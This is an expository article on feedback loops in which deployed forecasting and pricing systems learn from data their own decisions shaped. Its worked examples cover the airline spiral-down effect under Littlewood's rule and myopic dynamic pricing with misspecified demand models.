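# Self-reinforcing misspecification: when deployed learning systems train on data their own actions generated

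## How a system comes to learn from its own actions

Airlines sell identical seats at several fares, and software decides how many of the cheap ones to offer on each flight. This practice is called revenue management, and hotels, car-rental firms and cruise lines use it too. The software uses past sales to forecast how many people will pay the high fare, but those sales depended on which fares it had offered. If the forecasting method doesn't account for this, each new flight can make the forecast worse, until the airline is selling nearly all its seats at low fares to people who would have paid more. Researchers call this the spiral-down effect. It is the best-studied case of a wider problem, in which a system acts on a model of the world, records the results, and refits the model to data that its own actions shaped.

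### A flight with fifty customers

*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis that works through the main theory by hand, uses the example of a flight with 60 seats, a high fare of 400 and a low fare of 100. Fifty people want to fly. All of them would pay 400, but they will buy a ticket at 100 if one is on sale.

The airline does not know any of this about its customers. It sets a protection level, the number of seats it withholds from low-fare sale in case high-fare buyers turn up. If it protects all 60 seats, fifty people pay 400 and the airline earns 20,000, the most this flight can earn. If it protects 50, the first ten people to book get the low fare, the other forty pay 400, and revenue drops to 17,000.

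After that second flight, the database holds forty high-fare sales, although fifty people on the plane would have paid the high fare. The other ten bought the low fare because it was available, which is called buy-down, and were recorded as low-fare demand. A sale at 100 shows only that the customer's willingness to pay, the highest price he or she would accept, was at least 100.

An airline that mistakes those forty sales for all high-fare demand has a reason to protect fewer seats next time, which puts more cheap tickets on sale and lowers high-fare sales again. In Eijken's example, the same fifty people, with the same tastes, book every time. The airline first protects 60 seats and makes fifty high-fare sales, so it protects 50 on the next flight. It makes forty high-fare sales on that flight and on the two after it, cuts protection to 40, and then makes thirty.

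### The cycle, written out

Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) model this routine mathematically in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. They imagine one recurring flight, say the 8am Monday service from New York to Los Angeles. Before each departure, the airline chooses a control, which is the action the system sets each round. Here, the control is the protection level. After customers book and the plane leaves, the airline records a number that it regards as high-fare demand, updates its estimate, and uses it to choose the next Monday's control.

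In symbols, flight $k$ runs with protection level $L_{k-1}$ and produces an observed quantity $X_k$ with distribution $G(L_{k-1}, \cdot)$. From $X_1, \dots, X_k$ the airline estimates the distribution of high-fare demand as $\hat H_k$, which it uses to pick $L_k$. The trouble is that $\hat H_k$ does not take the protection level as an argument, even though the distribution of $X_k$ depends on that level.

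### Littlewood's rule

In 1972, Littlewood, of the British airline BOAC, proposed the rule that is usually used to turn a demand estimate into a protection level. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) derives it by comparing two uses of a single seat.

Suppose $x$ seats are left and somebody asks for one at the low fare $p_2$. If the airline sells, it earns $p_2$ for certain. If it refuses, the $x$th seat will earn the high fare $p_1$ only if at least $x$ high-fare customers come along later. Holding the seat is therefore worth $p_1 \cdot P(D_1 \ge x)$ on average, where $D_1$ is high-fare demand, and the airline should refuse as long as this is more than $p_2$. The probability falls as $x$ rises, so the protection level is the largest $x$ for which holding the seat is worth more than selling it. For a continuous demand distribution, the protection level $y$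 satisfies $P(D_1 > y) = p_2/p_1$, which makes it the $1 - p_2/p_1$ quantile of high-fare demand.

Kleywegt and colleagues use fares of 1 and 0.7 and a forecast in which high-fare demand is Poisson (the standard distribution for counts of independent arrivals) with mean 75. The chance that at least 70 high-fare customers come is about 0.73, so the airline should hold the 70th seat, which earns an expected 0.73 if held and 0.70 if sold now. The chance of at least 71 is about 0.69, so the 71st seat should go to the low-fare customer. The protection level is therefore 70, the 0.3 quantile of the forecast. It is below the expected demand of 75 because the low fare is already 70 percent of the high fare, so the airline has little to gain by holding a seat for a high-fare customer who may not come.

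The rule also explains the pause in Eijken's example. With fares of 400 and 100, the airline protects as many seats as the 0.75 quantile of its recorded sales. That quantile drops from fifty to forty only once three-quarters of the records are forty.

All of this assumes that $D_1$ has one fixed distribution, whatever else is on sale. Talluri and van Ryzin (2001), in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, found the same assumption in most of the models published up to then. The assumption was reasonable for the earliest discounts. American Airlines required passengers to buy its discount tickets 30 days ahead and stay at least seven days, and gave no refunds, so most business travellers could not use them. But the assumption holds only as well as such restrictions work. According to van Ryzin and Talluri, some customers get around them in practice,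 and fares are seldom far enough apart to keep the groups separate.

When customers who would pay the high fare buy the low fare instead, the model has a deeper fault than a wrong parameter value. Kleywegt and colleagues divide customers into type a, who buy only the high fare, type b, who buy only the low fare, and type ab, who buy either and prefer the cheaper. If there are any type ab customers, "high-fare demand" is not a well-defined quantity, because the number of people asking for a high-fare ticket depends on whether the low fare is open. No single distribution is right for every protection level. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude the true process, so no setting of its parameters is right. Data from more flights would correct a mean guessed at 75 when the truth was 60, but would not correct this fault. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*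 (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) defines the term similarly, for a learner whose initial set of candidate processes does not contain the true one.

### Two defects in the sales record

Sales mislead the airline in two ways, through buy-down and through censored demand. Censored demand has had more attention, and it occurs when a fare closes or the plane fills up and people who wanted that fare leave without appearing in the sales data. Airline forecasters still have to deal with it, and *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) lists it among the complications of forecasting. Part of the difficulty is that purchase records don't distinguish an hour when nobody came from an hour when somebody looked and left, as Talluri and van Ryzin point out. Airlines try to estimate the missing demand statistically, which they call "unconstraining".

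Censoring can start a decline even without buy-down. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) gives an example from stock-keeping, in which a standard forecasting method treats sales during a stockout as if they were demand. The forecast is too low, so the firm holds less stock and runs out more often, which makes the next forecast lower still. The example comes with the caveat, which also matters for airlines, that a real inventory manager would notice and overrule the forecast.

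Suppose an airline could record every customer it lost. That would cure censoring completely. It would do nothing for the flight with fifty customers, because that flight had 60 seats and the airline turned nobody away. The count of forty high-fare sales is a complete record, and it is still ten short of the number who would have paid 400. Kleywegt and colleagues write the fully observed case as

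$$X = D_a + D_{ab} - D_{ab}(L),$$

where $D_a$ and $D_{ab}$ are the numbers of type a and type ab customers, and $D_{ab}(L)$ is the number of type ab customers who arrive before the low fare closes. These last are the people who bought down. The formula subtracts them, and how many there are depends on the protection level $L$. To put them back, the airline would have to know what they would have done with the low fare closed, and a list of visitors, however complete, does not contain that.

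### Three ingredients, and what happens without them

Kleywegt and colleagues blame the combination of three conditions. The airline's actions affect its data, its model doesn't account for this, and the airline keeps updating the model from the data. Removing these conditions one at a time is a good way to distinguish the loop from similar failures.

If the airline does not update its protection level, a mistaken model leads only to a wrong decision. The second half of the example with fares of 1 and 0.7 shows this. The plane has 100 seats, and on average 50 type b customers come first, then 50 of type ab, then 50 of type a. The best protection level is 95, but the airline's model gives 70. At 70 the airline sells 30 seats at 0.7 and 70 at 1, for a revenue of about 91, where the best level would bring in a little over 96. The loss is about 6 percent and stays there. Kleywegt and colleagues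 then let the airline adjust its protection level, initially 100, using its own high-fare sales. In all ten of their simulated runs the level sank towards zero, the worst possible value, where revenue is barely above 70 and the loss is about a quarter.

If the airline's actions had no effect on its data, a misspecified model would settle on whichever wrong description fitted best. A recession or a new rival on the route could still take away high-fare customers, and cutting the protection level would then be the correct response. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) argues that real systems nearly always face both outside changes and changes caused by their own actions. It models the data as a weighted mixture of two parts. One comes from the distribution map, the function that gives the data each deployed model produces, and the other drifts independently of the deployed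 model.

The two causes are hard to tell apart from the record alone. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors signal a change in the data but don't identify its cause. Their own detector switches its predictions back and forth on a schedule and tests whether the data change in response. It worked well on artificial and partly artificial data, though it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs. An airline could run a similar test by protecting far more seats on a few flights than its forecast recommends. If buy-down caused the fall, high-fare sales recover at once (on Eijken's flight, protecting 60 seats brings back all fifty), but if a recession caused it, the plane leaves with empty seats.

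Noise is easier to rule out. Random variation raises a forecast about as often as it lowers it, and its effect shrinks as flights accumulate. Eijken's flight has no randomness, yet the protection level still falls. In this example, more data only make the airline more confident in a number that is too low.

A system whose model accounts for its own actions can still go wrong. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a learner who knows that outcomes follow a straight line in the chosen action, plus noise, but must estimate the line's intercept and slope. One of their examples is an advertiser learning how sales respond to spending. As the estimates settle, so does the spending, and after a long run of nearly identical budgets the advertiser cannot separate the effect of advertising from the sales that would have happened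 anyway. For a broad class of smooth decision rules, they prove that the learner almost never finds the true line. In this failure, called incomplete learning, the chosen actions stop producing the data that would correct the estimate. More varied budgets would fix this problem but not the airline's, because the airline's model cannot represent the dependence of high-fare sales on the protection level.

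All three ingredients together do not guarantee a decline either. If 70 flexible customers had wanted Eijken's 60 seats, and the airline had counted the ones it turned away, its estimate would have gone up. The journal version of *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) proves that the estimate goes down under certain conditions.

### Kinds of evidence

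A proof of that sort shows what must happen if customers and the airline behave as assumed, but not whether any actual airline meets those assumptions. It also covers only two fares on a single flight, which is much simpler than a working network.

Simulations can be far more detailed, and because the programmer specifies how customers behave, the true demand is known. A simulation can therefore measure exactly how much revenue a given mistake costs. The simulated airline in *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021), for instance, takes its forecasts from the true demand parameters, so forecast errors cannot affect the comparison. But the results hold only for the simulated customers, and the programmer chose how readily those customers switch to cheaper fares.

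Field records come from real customers, whose willingness to pay nobody observed. They also reflect other events at the time and the decisions of human analysts, who step in when the software does something odd. Air Canada tried new demand forecasts on part of its network, but according to *Assessing the Impact* (2021), Covid-19 arrived during the trial and changed revenue and schedules so drastically that nobody could measure the forecasts' effect. The paper's revenue estimates come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the true size of the effect.

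## Proofs for seat booking: when protection falls to zero

On Eijken's flight with fifty customers, the protection level fell from 60 to 40 within five departures, and it keeps falling until it reaches zero. Kleywegt and colleagues proved in 2006 that, under the same forecasting routine, the protection level falls to zero on any flight where every customer is flexible and there are fewer customers than seats.

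Eijken restates four propositions from that paper. Two are about flights with a fixed number of customers, where the outcome depends on whether the plane fills up, and two are about random sales, where it depends on how close together the fares are. The two pairs are consistent once the assumption behind the random cases is stated, although they seem to disagree at fares of 400 and 100, where protection falls to zero on the flight with fifty customers but tends to rise in the propositions about random sales.

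### What the airline counts

Kleywegt and colleagues give their airline Littlewood's rule and a forecasting method that is good in the sense that, if the distribution of high-fare counts converges over successive flights, the forecast must converge to the same distribution. The empirical distribution, which gives every past count equal weight, meets this requirement. So if protection goes wrong, the problem is what the airline counts and how it interprets the count, and a better way of averaging won't fix it.

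The routine works when there are no flexible (type ab) customers, all low-fare customers book before any high-fare ones, and the airline records everyone who asks for a high-fare ticket. The count is then $X = D_a$ whatever the protection level. Each flight therefore adds a draw from the true distribution of high-fare demand, the forecast converges to that distribution, and Littlewood's rule gives the best protection level.

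Now let the airline record only its sales. With capacity $c$ and protection level $L$, the count becomes

$$X = \min\{D_a,\; c - \min\{D_b, (c-L)^+\}\},$$

where $(c-L)^+$ means $c-L$, or zero if that is negative. High-fare sales can't exceed the seats that low-fare customers have left. If low-fare customers always take every seat open to them, the count can never be higher than $L$. An airline that starts with too little protection then has no way to find out, because the large counts that would correct it never enter the records. But this is closer to getting stuck than to spiralling.

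Flexible customers supply the downward pull. When all three types are present and the airline records only sales, Kleywegt and colleagues write the count as

$$X = D_a(L) + \min\{L,\; D_a - D_a(L) + D_{ab} - D_{ab}(L)\},$$

where $D_a(L)$ is the number of type a customers who arrive before the low fare closes. These people pay the high fare even though the cheap one is still on sale. The second term covers everybody who pays the high fare afterwards, and there are only $L$ seats for them. If the airline also records the people it turns away, the limit of $L$ drops out and the formula shrinks to $D_a + D_{ab} - D_{ab}(L)$. The propositions about fixed numbers of customers use this complete count, which is generous to the airline.

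### Fifty customers and sixty seats

Suppose all $d$ customers are flexible. The low fare stays open until $L$ seats remain, so the first $c - L$ customers buy at the low fare and the airline counts the rest as high-fare demand:

$$X = \left[d - (c-L)^+\right]^+.$$

With 60 seats and 50 customers, this comes to $L - 10$ for any protection level $L$ between 10 and 60. The plane always leaves with ten empty seats. These are always protected seats, because the low-fare seats sell first, so the airline gets ten fewer high-fare buyers than the number it protected seats for.

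Eijken follows the flight from the best possible start, with forecasts from the empirical distribution.

| Flights | Protection level | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5 to 16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17 to 64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65 to 256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 to 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
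| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Revenue reaches its minimum at flight 257, when the airline still protects ten seats. Nobody wants those ten seats at any price, so the airline loses no revenue when it stops protecting them at flight 1,025.

Each stage lasts about four times as long as the one before because the airline keeps every record. At these fares, protection drops only when three-quarters of all the records are at the new, lower count. When the count falls to 30 on flight 5, the airline has four higher records. It therefore needs twelve records of 30, which it reaches on flight 16. At the next stage it has sixteen higher records, so it needs forty-eight flights at the new count.

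In general, suppose the airline has $n$ records when the count drops. Protection drops again after flight $m$, where $m$ is the first flight at which

$$\frac{m-n}{m} \ge 1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m \ge n \cdot \frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

So the multiplier is the high fare divided by the low fare. If the low fare rises to 200, the multiplier is two instead of four, and revenue stops falling at flight 17, at 10,000 instead of 5,000. Revenue falls for fewer flights, and by less, when the fares are closer together.

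For a weekly service, flight 257 comes almost five years after the first, but much of the loss comes early, so the airline has less time to notice the problem than those five years suggest. Over the first 256 flights, it earns about 2.3 million, compared with the 5.12 million it would have earned by leaving protection at 60. A shorter memory would make the losses worse. If the airline forecast from the latest flight alone, protection would drop by ten every time, and revenue would reach its minimum on flight 6.

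Proposition 1 of the 2006 paper is the general result: if demand is fixed and below capacity, the protection level never rises, and after a finite number of flights it reaches zero and stays there. The proof starts from the fact that $X$ is below $L$ whenever $L$ is above zero. Every new record therefore lies below the current level and can't raise the quantile. Eventually the low records make up the required share and the level falls. Once it reaches zero, the airline sells no high-fare tickets and has no reason to protect any seats.

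The number of flights before protection reaches zero is finite but can be very large, so in practice the number of empty seats matters as much as the direction of the spiral. Suppose 59 people want the 60 seats. Only one seat goes empty, so protection falls one seat at a time, and each step still takes four times as long as the last. At flight 257 the airline is protecting 55 seats and earning 22,100, about 6 percent below the best possible 23,600. With fifty customers, the loss had reached 75 percent by the same flight. The proposition still holds for the airline with 59 customers, but its protection level reaches zero only after roughly $10^{35}$ flights.

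### Sixty customers, then seventy

With sixty customers for the sixty seats, the formula gives $X = L$, so the airline sells exactly as many high-fare tickets as the number of seats it protects. An airline that starts at 60 stays there and earns 24,000 a flight. If it starts at 20, it sells twenty tickets at 400 and forty at 100, earns 12,000, and stays at 20. Eijken correctly reports that there is no spiral here, but the second airline still loses half its possible revenue on every flight, even though its records always match its forecast.

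With seventy customers, the error is in the opposite direction. If the airline protects 20 seats, the first forty customers buy at the low fare and the other thirty count as high-fare demand, including ten who can't get a seat, so the count is $L + 10$. The airline protects 20, 30, 40, 50, 50 and then 60 seats, and by the sixth flight everyone on board pays 400. By Proposition 2, when fixed demand $d$ exceeds capacity, protection never falls from a starting level at or below capacity, and after finitely many flights both the level and the count equal $d$. The airline ends up forecasting seventy high-fare customers, which is the number who would pay that fare.

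So the same mistaken model can lead the airline to the right answer. The error helps in this case because the people the airline turns away outnumber the seats it leaves empty.

The protection level climbs in six flights, though it took hundreds to fall. At these fares it is a high quantile, so it rises as soon as a little over a quarter of the records are higher, but falls only when three-quarters are lower. When the discount is small, the level falls more easily than it rises. With fares of 1 and 0.7, for example, records below the current level need to make up only 30 percent of the total to bring it down, while records above it need to make up more than 70 percent to raise it.

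The upward spiral also depends on counting the customers the airline turns away. If the airline records only sales, the count on the flight with seventy customers is $\min\{L, L+10\} = L$, and the protection level doesn't change. Unconstraining would help a lot here because it can allow a correction on a full flight, but it can't stop the decline on a flight with empty seats, where the airline turns nobody away.

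### Other customers, and numbers that vary

A flight where everybody is flexible is an extreme case. Suppose that twenty of the fifty customers buy only the high fare and that they book last. The complete count becomes the larger of 20 and $L - 10$. Protection falls through 50, 40 and 30 as before, but stops at 20 instead of reaching zero, because the count there is also 20. The airline still ends up earning only 11,000 out of a possible 20,000.

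The floor holds only if the airline has seats for the customers who buy only the high fare, or at least counts those it turns away. In the 100-seat flight that Kleywegt and colleagues simulated, a third of the customers bought only the high fare, yet protection sank towards zero. The earlier customers, about 100 on average, left few seats beyond the protected ones for these customers, who booked last, and the airline recorded only sales.

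Demand also varies from flight to flight. Eijken takes a flight on which everybody is flexible, the airline counts them all, and the total number $D$ is random. From the formula for $X$,

$$P(X \ge L) = P(D \ge \max\{c, L\}).$$

As long as the airline protects no more seats than the plane has, a new record is at or above the current protection level only when the flight has enough customers to fill every seat. If that never happens, the protection level can only fall or stay where it is, and because it can't go below zero, it must converge. Eijken's result does not show that the limit is zero, whereas Proposition 1 does for constant demand.

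When some flights do have more customers than seats, the same formula suggests where the protection level will drift. Littlewood's rule keeps the level steady on average when the count exceeds it on a share $p_2/p_1$ of flights. On this flight, the count exceeds the protection level exactly when demand exceeds capacity, whatever the value of $L$, so there is usually no intermediate level at which protection settles. At fares of 400 and 100, protection should climb if demand exceeds capacity on more than a quarter of flights, and fall towards zero if it does so less often. At fares of 1 and 0.7, demand would have to exceed capacity on more than 70 percent of flights for protection to climb. This argument describes average movement and does not prove convergence, but it agrees with both fixed-demand propositions, where demand exceeds capacity on either none of the flights or all of them.

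### The fare-ratio thresholds

Propositions 6 and 7 assume that the count on each flight is random, with a mean equal to the current protection level, and do not model the customers. The outcome then depends on the shape of the distribution and the ratio of the fares.

Take normally distributed counts first, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that the airline knows. It estimates the mean by averaging its past counts, and Littlewood's rule adds a fixed number of seats to that average (or subtracts them):

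$$L_k = M_k + \sigma z_\gamma, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1},$$

where $M_k$ is the average after $k$ flights and $z_\gamma$ is the $\gamma$ quantile of the standard normal distribution. Each new count changes the average by $1/k$ of its distance from it. Writing the average in terms of the previous protection level gives

$$L_k = L_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k}\left(X_k - L_{k-1} + \sigma z_\gamma\right).$$

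By assumption $X_k$ equals $L_{k-1}$ on average, so those two terms cancel and the expected change is $\sigma z_\gamma / k$. These changes shrink as $k$ grows, but their total is still infinite because the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ has no upper limit. The sign of $z_\gamma$ sets their direction, and it is negative when $\gamma$ is below one half. Protection therefore spirals down when the low fare is more than half the high fare, and up when it is less than half.

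With fares of 1 and 0.7 and a standard deviation of ten seats, protection falls by about 27 seats on average over the first hundred flights, and by only about 12 more over the next nine hundred.

If the low fare is exactly half the high fare, the protection level has no systematic tendency to rise or fall. It converges to a random number centred on its starting value, with a standard deviation of about $1.28\sigma$. The first flight alone contributes about 61 percent of the variance. Two airlines with identical routes could settle a couple of dozen seats apart because one had higher demand on its first flight.

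Taken literally, the normal model implies that the protection level goes to plus or minus infinity, which is impossible on a real aircraft. In a passage that Eijken quotes, Kleywegt and colleagues concede that normally distributed counts are unrealistic and say they studied them because so much earlier work had used them.

Exponentially distributed counts at least can't be negative. If the forecast is exponential with mean $M_k$, the chance that demand exceeds $L$ is $e^{-L/M_k}$. Setting this equal to $p_2/p_1$ gives

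$$L_k = M_k \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

The rule now multiplies the average instead of adding to it. Call the multiplier $r$. The same substitution as before gives an expected protection level of

$$E[L_k \mid \text{past}] = L_{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

If $r$ is below one, the level shrinks by a small proportion on each flight and converges to zero. This happens when $p_1/p_2$ is less than $e$, meaning the low fare is more than about 37 percent of the high fare. With fares of 1 and 0.7, $r$ is about 0.36, and after a hundred flights the expected protection level is 2 percent of its starting value.

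At exactly $1/e$, the protection level again converges to a random finite number. The result is weaker below $1/e$, where the proposition proves that the level grows without limit in runs where a rescaled version of it has a positive limit, but does not cover the other runs.

One half and $1/e$ both come from comparing Littlewood's quantile with the mean of the forecast. Protection falls when the quantile is below the mean. In a normal distribution, half the probability lies above the mean. An exponential distribution has a long upper tail that raises the mean, so only $1/e$ of the probability lies above it. An airline whose low fare is 45 percent of its high fare would therefore see its protection rise under normal counts and collapse under exponential ones, even if its customers behaved the same on average.

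Eijken remarks that real low fares are often more than half the high fare, and concludes that the spiral could well occur in practice. The remark about fares may be right, but the conclusion depends as much on the assumption about the mean as on the fare ratio.

### When does the mean count equal the protection level?

The flight with sixty customers and sixty seats satisfies the assumption exactly, since $X = L$. With fifty customers the count is ten below the protection level, and with seventy it is ten above. The thresholds therefore describe a flight balanced between the two spirals, where the average count neither lowers nor raises protection. Only the effect of the quantile remains, so the outcome depends only on the ratio of the fares.

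It is easy to put the imbalance back. Suppose that counts are normal but fall short of the protection level by $g$ on average. The expected change becomes

$$\frac{\sigma z_\gamma - g}{k}.$$

With fares of 400 and 100, a standard deviation of ten and an average shortfall of ten, the quantile raises protection by about 6.7 divided by $k$ and the shortfall lowers it by 10 divided by $k$, so the level falls. Protection can collapse this way on the flight with fifty customers even though its fare ratio, one quarter, is on the safe side of both thresholds.

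With that shortfall, the threshold for normal counts drops from 0.5 to about 0.16, so the airline would need a low fare below 64 to keep protection from falling to zero. If the count exceeded the protection level by ten on average, the threshold would rise to about 0.84, and most discounts would avoid that outcome. An airline that checked its fares only against the 0.5 threshold could therefore be wrong about whether protection would fall to zero, whichever result it got.

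The assumption also can't hold at every protection level. Once the airline protects the whole plane, the low fare is closed, buy-down stops, and further protection can't attract more high-fare customers. The count then reflects how many people want to fly at the high fare. So an upward spiral has a limit on a real flight, even if it has none in the formulas. A downward spiral also has a limit if some customers buy only the high fare and the airline counts them. The two propositions are better evidence of which way protection starts to move than of where it settles.

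### A forecast that matches the records

At the end of the decline on Eijken's flight, the airline forecasts no high-fare demand. It therefore protects no seats and sells no high-fare tickets, which confirms the forecast and makes zero a stable point in the general theory of retraining. The early records of fifty, forty and thirty are still in the database, but their share shrinks with every departure, and the estimated distribution converges to one that puts all its probability on zero demand.

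Suppose somebody correctly tells the airline that 50 people would pay the high fare. Under Littlewood's rule, the airline protects 50 seats, but 10 of those people buy at the low fare before it closes, so the airline counts only 40 high-fare sales. The correct forecast is off by 10 on the next flight, while the forecast of zero is never off. A manager who judged the two forecasts by later high-fare sales would reject the correct one.

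This makes the failure hard for the airline to detect. The obvious remedies for a bad forecast, collecting more data and checking the forecast against the records, fail on this flight. More data drives the forecast to zero, and the forecast then matches the records. Complete records don't help either, since the database already includes all fifty customers.

*Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty* (Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2012) extended the analysis beyond airlines. A newsvendor must decide how many papers to stock before knowing how many people will want one, and the best choice is again a quantile of demand. The paper considers decision makers who use such a rule with the empirical distribution and ignore the effect of their decisions on demand. It gives conditions under which the cycle of estimating and deciding converges. In the limit, the model appears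 consistent with the data, but the decisions can be arbitrarily bad.

In the sixty-seat example, once protection reaches zero, the airline earns $p_2/p_1$ of what it could, so the share it loses can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent if the fares are far enough apart. But a wider gap also slows the fall in protection. With fares of 400 and 4, the airline would eventually lose 99 percent of its revenue, but only after a hundred million flights. A theorem about the limit doesn't give the speed, which may matter more to a real airline planning a few years ahead.

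The natural fix is a model that allows for flexible customers. Cooper and Li (2012), in *On the Use of Buy Up as a Model of Customer Choice*, study an airline that uses such a model and updates its estimates flight by flight. In the model, each customer who can't get the low fare buys the high fare with some fixed probability. On the flight with fifty customers, this could be exactly right, with the probability set to one. But the airline would have to adopt the model in time. From flight 257 onwards every customer gets the low fare, so new flights would add nothing to the airline's estimate of what customers do when the low fare is closed.

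## Proofs for pricing: learning the wrong demand curve

Sellers can also stop collecting the data they need to set prices, even if their model is correct. A typical pricing system fits a demand curve (expected sales at each price) to past prices and sales, then charges whatever price looks best on that curve. The next sale adds a data point, but only at the price picked using the old estimate. Researchers call this rule myopic because it ignores how much the seller could learn from charging a given price.

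### A price that teaches nothing

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller whose model family is correct. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is true, but not which one, and customers arrive one at a time. In the paper's linear example, the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ (the steep curve) or $0.8 - 0.3p$ (the flat one). The best price is 0.78 under the steep curve and 1.33 under the flat one.

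The curves cross at a price of 1, where the chance of a sale is one half under both. The seller therefore learns nothing about which curve is correct from a sale or a refusal at that price.

Let $q$ be the probability that the seller gives to the flat curve. The myopic price is then

$$\frac{1.4 - 0.6q}{2(0.9 - 0.6q)},$$

which equals 1 when $q$ is two-thirds. A seller with exactly that belief charges 1, learns nothing, and charges 1 again forever.

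The seller can get stuck at two-thirds without starting there. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with linear curves, the belief can never cross two-thirds from either side. As the belief nears two-thirds, the price approaches 1, the two curves make nearly the same prediction, and each customer moves the belief by less.

Suppose the seller starts at one half. If the flat curve is true, the belief would have to pass two-thirds to reach the truth, so it gets stuck with certainty. If the steep curve is true, the belief either falls to zero, which is correct, or gets stuck. Because Bayesian beliefs don't drift on average, the average final belief must equal the starting one. Writing $s$ for the chance of getting stuck when the steep curve is true,

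$$\tfrac12 = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot s \cdot \tfrac23,$$

so $s$ is one half. Overall, this seller fails to find the truth three times in four.

At a price of 1, the seller earns 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.54 on the steep curve or 0.53 on the flat one. This loss of 6 to 8 percent continues indefinitely, but small price experiments are enough to prevent it. When Harrison and colleagues banned prices within 0.2 of the price where the curves cross, the average total loss in their simulations levelled off at about seven customers' worth of revenue, even after 10,000 customers.

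Some myopic sellers find the true demand curve without help. In another of their examples, with S-shaped (logit) curves, the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 0.54. The jump skips 0.95, the price where the curves cross, so the seller quickly learns which curve is true.

### When the price follows the forecast error

A seller with a wrong model can go astray even when its prices vary a good deal. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, consider demand that depends on price and on some feature $x$, such as the season:

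$$d = bp + f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is negative and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The seller assumes $d = a + bp + cx + \nu$. It is right about the effect of price, but it replaces the curve $f(x)$ with a straight line. The seller's error term is therefore

$$\nu = f(x) - (a + cx) + \varepsilon,$$

which depends on $x$. So does the price, because the seller charges more when it expects more demand. If prices tend to be high when $\nu$ is high, the regression gives price the credit for sales that the season produced, and customers look less sensitive to price than they are. This correlation between price and error is called price endogeneity.

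A small example shows how the error can reinforce itself. A shop has quiet, normal and busy weeks, with baseline demand of 80, 140 and 220, and loses 10 sales for each unit it adds to the price. The best prices are 4, 7 and 11, but company policy forbids any price below 7, so the shop starts with the best prices it is allowed to charge, which are 7, 7 and 11. It then fits its straight-line model to the latest three weeks, one of each kind, and sets new prices.

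| Round | Prices (quiet, normal, busy) | Sales | Revenue | Estimated effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 11 | 10, 70, 110 | 1,770 | −5 |
| 2 | 7, 10.5, 16.5 | 10, 35, 55 | 1,345 | −2 |
| 3 | 7, 14, 22 | 10, 0, 0 | 70 | +10 |

In round 1, the normal week sells 60 more units than the quiet week at the same price. The model assumes that the busy week would sell 60 more than the normal week, so the shop expects 130 sales at a price of 7. It sells 110 at a price of 11 and concludes that raising the price by 4 reduced sales by 20. The true reduction was 40, because the busy week would have sold 150 at a price of 7. The fitted line passes through all three records exactly but shows only half the true effect of price. By round 3, it shows demand rising with price.

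A real shop would notice that something was wrong in round 3. It would also do better if it kept its old records, because comparing normal weeks at 7 and at 10.5 shows the effect of price directly, and pooling the first two rounds gives an estimate of −9.1. But keeping every record does not guarantee an accurate estimate. In the main simulation by Nambiar and colleagues, the myopic seller refitted its model to its whole history for 5,000 periods. The true effect was −0.90, but the seller's estimate ended at −0.50, the edge of the range the researchers allowed.

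The price floor helps create the correlation between prices and the model's errors. Nambiar and colleagues attribute this correlation to the wrong model, but a step in one of their proofs implies that the errors are uncorrelated with any price that is a linear function of the feature. The correlation therefore also requires a nonlinear pricing rule, and limits on prices are enough to make the rule nonlinear. In their simulation, the lowest allowed price would bind over about 27 percent of the feature's range even if the seller used the best possible linear model.

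### Random price shocks

The remedy that Nambiar and colleagues propose is to toss a coin each period and add a small amount $\Delta$ to the myopic price or subtract it. The seller then estimates the effect of price from the shocks alone:

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum \Delta_t d_t}{\sum \Delta_t^2}.$$

The coin flip is independent of the season and the noise, so when the seller multiplies demand by the shock and averages, everything except the shock's effect tends to zero. Econometricians call the shock an instrument, meaning a variable that moves the price but has no other connection to demand. Once the seller has $\hat b$, it fits the baseline to the part of demand that $\hat b$ does not explain.

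Adding the shocks is not enough if the seller keeps using ordinary regression. Suppose the shop varies its round 1 prices by 1 in either direction, even when that takes them below the floor. With plenty of data, ordinary regression gives an estimate of −7.6. With shocks of 0.5 the estimate is −6.1, and as the shocks shrink it returns to −5. Using the shocks as an instrument gives −10 whatever their size, although smaller shocks require more data. In the 5,000-period simulation, a seller who added shrinking shocks and used ordinary regression ended at −0.50, the same as the seller who added none. Using the shocks as an instrument gave −0.91.

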